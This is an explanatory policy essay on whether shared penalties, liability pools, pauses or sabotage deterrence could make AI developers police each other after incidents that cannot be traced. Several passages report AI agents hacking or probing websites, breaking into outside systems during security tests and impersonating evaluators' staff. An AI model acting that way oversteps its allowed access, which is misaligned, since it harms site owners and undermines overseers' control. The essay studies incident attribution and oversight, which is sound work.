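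Xiaomi, which turned out to have built the anonymous model that people attributed to DeepSeek in March, is not among the six companies in the September advisory. Even if it has never distilled an American model, the chip rule applies to it because its headquarters are in Beijing. Opening a subsidiary in Singapore wouldn't help, since the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is based. Unless it moved the whole company out of China, Xiaomi could only rent less than the threshold, use Chinese chips, or hope that its data centre gets a licence.

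Officials will review licence applications case by case, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). This could allow something like an exemption, but the data centre applies for the licence, not the developer. Some operators may prefer to find other customers, and The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were already sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand.

Proving innocence would be difficult too. A developer could open its training data to inspectors, but that would reveal its trade secrets. The data would also contain some answers from American models even if nobody had distilled them, because people post such answers online. Since the transfer stations hide their customers' identities, a developer can't easily show that suspicious requests came from someone else. The melamine study suggests that a certificate from the Chinese government would probably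 not persuade Washington either.

Suppose distillation saves a developer $50 million and losing foreign computing costs it $100 million. If sanctions cut off every Chinese developer, one that abstains loses the computing too, so it would be $50 million better off distilling. Suppose instead that officials refuse licences for 80% of the developers that distil and 20% of those that don't. Abstaining then saves a developer (0.8 − 0.2) × $100 million = $60 million on average, which is more than the $50 million it would save by distilling.

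Without that link, the rule may even encourage what the advisory condemns. The three agencies say distillation makes a model faster and cheaper to develop, and that kind of shortcut is more useful to a company that has just lost much of its computing power.

The rule doesn't give Chinese developers a reason to police each other either. The licence requirement applies to them because they are headquartered in China, so it would stay even if they all stopped distilling. The Entity List could deter better, because the government adds companies to it for things it suspects them of doing. But in June the government shelved more than 100 listings for diplomatic reasons. A developer that expects future listings to depend on relations between Washington and Beijing has little reason to think restraint will keep it off the list.

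## Mutual policing among AI developers

Unlike the American chip rule, a penalty that followed only from an actual incident might give AI developers a reason to police each other. It could take three forms:

- a pause or tighter rules for every developer after an incident that nobody can trace;
- a common insurance or liability pool that pays for the damage whoever caused it;
- retaliation by a state against every rival AI project that might be responsible.

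People have proposed something close to each of these, but apparently not the full version, in which all developers suffer because investigators can't tell which one is guilty.

Some AI incidents are already hard to trace. The research group Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. The tactics resembled those of agents that Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but the group wrote, "We do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The attempts apparently failed, but if they had succeeded, Canada would have had a leading suspect without proof.

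### A pause for every developer

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers "collectively halt progress while safety measures catch up", as The US News put it in *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high*. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most detailed plan. He wants developers to coordinate with help from the United States and other governments. Some other executives resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

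These proposals respond to rising danger in general, not to an incident by an unknown developer. OpenAI has paused training after incidents, but it knew that the agents involved were its own, and no other developer had to stop. It first stopped training its models in July, after disclosing that its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company stopped again in September, after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. President Trump said at the time that the country would not be "putting on brakes", so developers have little reason to expect his administration to impose a pause on all of them.

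A compulsory pause would also hurt some developers much more than others. Suppose it halts only the largest training runs. The leading developer loses $5 billion in delayed sales. A smaller one loses $200 million but can keep training and catch up, which is worth $500 million to it. The smaller firm gains $300 million from the pause, so it has no financial reason to prevent the incident that would trigger it.

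A pause is easier to defend as a precaution than as a punishment. Aviation authorities sometimes ground every aircraft of one type while they look for the cause of a crash, without blaming the airlines that fly it. If all five developers use similar methods and nobody knows what went wrong, pausing all five may prevent a second disaster. A pause justified this way should end when investigators find the fault, even if they never find out whose model caused the harm.

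### A common liability pool

Lawmakers who designed nuclear liability had a similar worry about rare but enormous losses. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying their approach to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would bear "limited, strict, and exclusive third party liability" for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

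- Limited liability has a cap. Trout thinks a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less business but not take more care.
- Strict liability means that victims don't have to prove the developer was careless.
- Exclusive liability means that only the developer pays, and not the businesses that use its model.

Somebody still has to identify the developer, so victims of an untraced incident would have nobody to claim from. Developers would share the insurance. Trout wants it to be compulsory, partly because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risks, and a premium makes them pay now for a distant danger. He expects insurers to pool their funds to offer such large cover. Developers could also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

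Trout comes closest to discussing mutual policing when he explains why the nuclear industry regulated itself successfully. He lists peer pressure and "shared liability in the form of fragile public trust" among the causes, and he suggests strengthening both among AI developers. But the shared liability he means is a damaged reputation, which no authority imposes.

Other papers draw on different parts of the nuclear system. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI and discusses the nuclear industry's liability caps and inspections. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes layered nuclear insurance, in which the state pays once claims exceed what private insurers can cover. It warns that the parties to an AI scheme may argue over what counts as an "AI incident".

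In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission came closer to holding every suspect liable. It considered products made of parts from several cooperating firms. If a victim could show that one of the parts caused the harm but not which one, the group recommended making all the firms liable for the whole loss. Those firms can agree in advance, by contract, who checks what. Five competing developers have no such contracts, though a compulsory pool could create them.

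### Sabotage of rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI much better than people at nearly all mental tasks) could dominate all others. They therefore argue that any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage" by its rivals, for example through cyberattacks on its data centres. They dismiss voluntary moratoria as ineffective.

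MAIM targets a particular project before it succeeds, so it is not collective punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency because it "lowers the risk of blanket sabotage". Fewer mistaken attacks give states more reason to keep their projects harmless. Suppose a state would lose $50 billion if rivals sabotaged its AI project, and rivals sabotage 80% of dangerous projects and, by mistake, 30% of harmless ones. Keeping its project harmless then saves the state $25 billion on average. If inspections cut the mistakes to 10%, it saves $35 billion. If rivals sabotaged every project they could find, it would save nothing.

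In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could tell who had attacked them. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or attack without a clear chain of command. They ask, "Who do you punish when an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks you?" *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also considers the possibility that confident attribution becomes impossible.

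Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". A state that fears sabotage may hold back even if it could never prove who did it.

That reply works for the saboteur's identity, but the saboteur still has to know which project to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is difficult when at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models. If China bought chips for an ordinary cloud service, a government might mistake the purchase for a rush to build superintelligence. It might also miss a breakthrough that needed few chips. *Refining MAIM* likewise calls the proposed red lines "unclear and unmonitorable". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research would be a recognisable red line, and that under most projections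 rivals would have months or years to detect it before it produced superintelligence.

Retaliation against every suspect is more likely to come from the victim of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney mention, as a risky alternative to accepting MAIM, that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation for any such attack. If an unknown rival then wrecked an American data centre, Washington would have to attack several countries, guess which one was responsible or break its commitment.

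### What watching a competitor is worth

A fine gives a simpler measure of the incentive to police others. Suppose each of the five developers must pay $1 billion if any one of them causes an untraced disaster, and each has a 5% chance of causing one in a given year. Monitoring could cut that risk to 2%. The chance that at least one of a firm's four competitors triggers the penalty is then:

- 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% without monitoring;
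- 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% with monitoring.

The fall of about 10.8 percentage points is worth roughly $108 million a year to each firm. (It is worth slightly less, about $102 million, if the firm's own risk stays at 5%, because a firm that causes a disaster itself has to pay anyway.)

Monitoring also gives each firm more reason to be careful itself, because the chance that none of the other four triggers the fine rises from 81% to 92%.

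But each firm also benefits from monitoring that others pay for. Suppose the whole reduction takes five steps, each costing $20 million a year, and every step protects all five firms no matter who pays.

| Step | Saves each firm | Saves all five | Worth $20 million to one firm? | Worth it to all five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $250 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $30 million | $150 million | Yes | Yes |
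| 3 | $15 million | $75 million | No | Yes |
| 4 | $8 million | $40 million | No | Yes |
| 5 | $5 million | $25 million | No | Yes |

Acting together, the firms would buy all five steps for $100 million, or $20 million per firm. A firm deciding alone would buy only two. Once somebody has paid for those two, no firm buys any more, so total spending falls to $40 million, an average of $8 million per firm. Spending may fall to zero if each firm waits for another to begin.

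A pooled insurer could avoid this problem because, if it had to pay all five penalties, it would receive the whole saving from each step and could charge the cost to every member. Trout makes a similar point about safety research, which competing insurers would each leave to the others. He adds that the American nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join INPO, the industry's inspectorate, so no member can leave the inspections to the rest.

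All these figures are invented, and the fall from 5% to 2% is the most doubtful. Watching a competitor reduces its risk only if the watcher can learn something useful and act on it.

### What developers can see of each other

The main channel between competitors is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

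- weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get round their safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members have used the agreement to exchange collections of such prompts and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about distillation by Chinese companies.

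The agreement covers cooperation against outsiders who threaten all the members, but it doesn't let Anthropic inspect OpenAI. It lists nine permitted uses for shared information, such as improving safeguards and testing models, and none covers judging or penalising another member.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Competitors can therefore find and publicize faults in each other's products, but tests of public models would not reveal a stolen model, an agent that had escaped during training or a plan to release something anonymously.

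Employees know much more, and they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Many of the large developers are based in California, which does not enforce most contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. A recruit may know how carefully a former employer guards its models, but trade secret law limits what she can tell her new one. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation.

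Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures to governments. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious public danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. In the European Union, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. These laws help employees report their own company, but they don't let competitors inspect it. The California law also does not list competitors or outside evaluators among those who may receive protected reports.

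### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can see things that companies would never show a competitor. Amodei's plan would give them "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Such access could reveal risks that tests of public models miss. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two AI researchers warned that companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they run internally.

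An evaluator that works for several developers may also notice a problem they share. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside systems in May 2026 during tests by the security company Irregular. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, saying the models had live internet access although they had been told they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed all the break-ins were part of the same issue.

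But testing can cause incidents as well as reveal them. In October, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) described agents that had probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. A set of only developers as suspects might therefore omit a company whose mistake led to the harm.

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees are allowed to tell them. In October 2026 this became part of a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was being dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR.

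OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company did not link the dismissals to METR, and Wang said it told her the reason was related to access to an executive's email, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The researchers fear that OpenAI could use the case to limit METR's access.

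It is unclear from the public statements who is right. Either way, staff who deal with evaluators need to know exactly what they may share. If they are unsure, they will probably share less, and even an evaluator with a badge and a laptop may not hear about an important incident. Evaluators would depend less on each employee's judgement if a rule entitled them to specified records.

### Reasons not to police a competitor

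Competition law limits what developers can do about a careless competitor. An agreement to delay new models reduces output, and American law normally treats agreements to reduce output much like agreements to fix prices. Joint punishment is legally risky too. In the 1930s, American dress designers tried to stop others from copying their designs by refusing to sell to shops that stocked the copies. Their guild enforced the boycott with inspectors, fines and a private tribunal. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the boycott was illegal, even if the copying was wrong. Developers that jointly cut off a reckless competitor from computing power could face a similar case unless a law authorised them to do so.

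Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI than they were for nuclear power. Most American nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions, so a visiting engineer from another company could learn little that would win customers. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training methods could learn a great deal that would help Google compete.

The threat of a penalty may also encourage secrecy, as Levi warned about nuclear states. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly if participants fear that sharing will expose them to regulatory penalty". Its members have an obvious interest in saying so, but penalties do give developers a reason to withhold information.

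Companies already take time to disclose break-ins. Irregular told the developers about the May break-ins in late July, but the developers' public announcements were spread over seven weeks, and Google did not confirm its part until September. They may have had good reasons to investigate first, but a billion-dollar penalty would give them another reason to wait.

False accusations and imitation are risks here too, since a competitor could copy the pattern of activity that Transluce linked to OpenAI. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which covers attacks by states, says that a working accountability system would need a standard of evidence, including a rule against relying on classified evidence the accused cannot test. A developer accused on the basis of a competitor's confidential logs would need the same protection.

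### Developers outside the group

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other companies, but many developers of open-weight models are abroad, and some release their work anonymously. An American regulator can't easily fine these developers, and Google can't inspect them.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is about cyber operations by states, separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who gave the command. Investigators might establish that an attack used a modified DeepSeek model and still not know who ran it. Fining every developer would then put pressure on the wrong people, because the unknown culprit is one of the model's users.

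Adding developers to the group doesn't solve this. If twelve developers each have a 5% yearly risk of triggering the penalty, each faces a 43% chance that at least one of the other eleven will trigger it in a given year. Each developer therefore has more reason to monitor the others, but it also has to monitor far more of them.

### Features that would help

A shared penalty would therefore work best in a small group that a law defines in advance. California's law already identifies the most advanced developers as those that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. A penalty could apply to the firms above such a threshold, but only after incidents that no smaller developer could have caused. That condition would exclude a hacking attempt with widely available tools, but the anonymous release in the hypothetical case might meet it.

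A reduced penalty could encourage early reporting. Suppose a developer that promptly reports its own disaster pays $400 million and the others pay nothing, while silence costs every firm $1 billion if outsiders discover what happened. The developer does better to report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%. If giving evaluators badges and laptops raises that chance from 30% to 50%, reporting becomes worthwhile without a larger fine. Ordinary fines for concealment would do little here because the maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the shared penalty.

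Audited firms could also earn an exemption. This would protect careful developers and give them a reason to let evaluators in, but it would weaken mutual policing. A fully exempt firm would not be penalized for a competitor's disaster, so it would have no reason to pay for monitoring. If an audit instead cut the penalty by 80%, the monitoring in the example would still be worth about $22 million a year to each firm. The regulator has to decide whether to rely mainly on auditors or competitors for monitoring. Auditors seem better for AI because they can examine a company's records without taking its secrets to a competitor.

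Finally, the law should cap each firm's liability, so that insurers can offer cover and a single incident doesn't bankrupt innocent start-ups. A cap of 5% of yearly revenue would be $1 billion for a developer with revenue of $20 billion and $10 million for one with $200 million. The monitoring would be worth $108 million a year to the large firm and about $1 million to the small one. Large developers would therefore do most of the policing, as the wealthy chief pledges did in English tithings. The government or a wider insurance fund would have to compensate victims for any loss above the caps.
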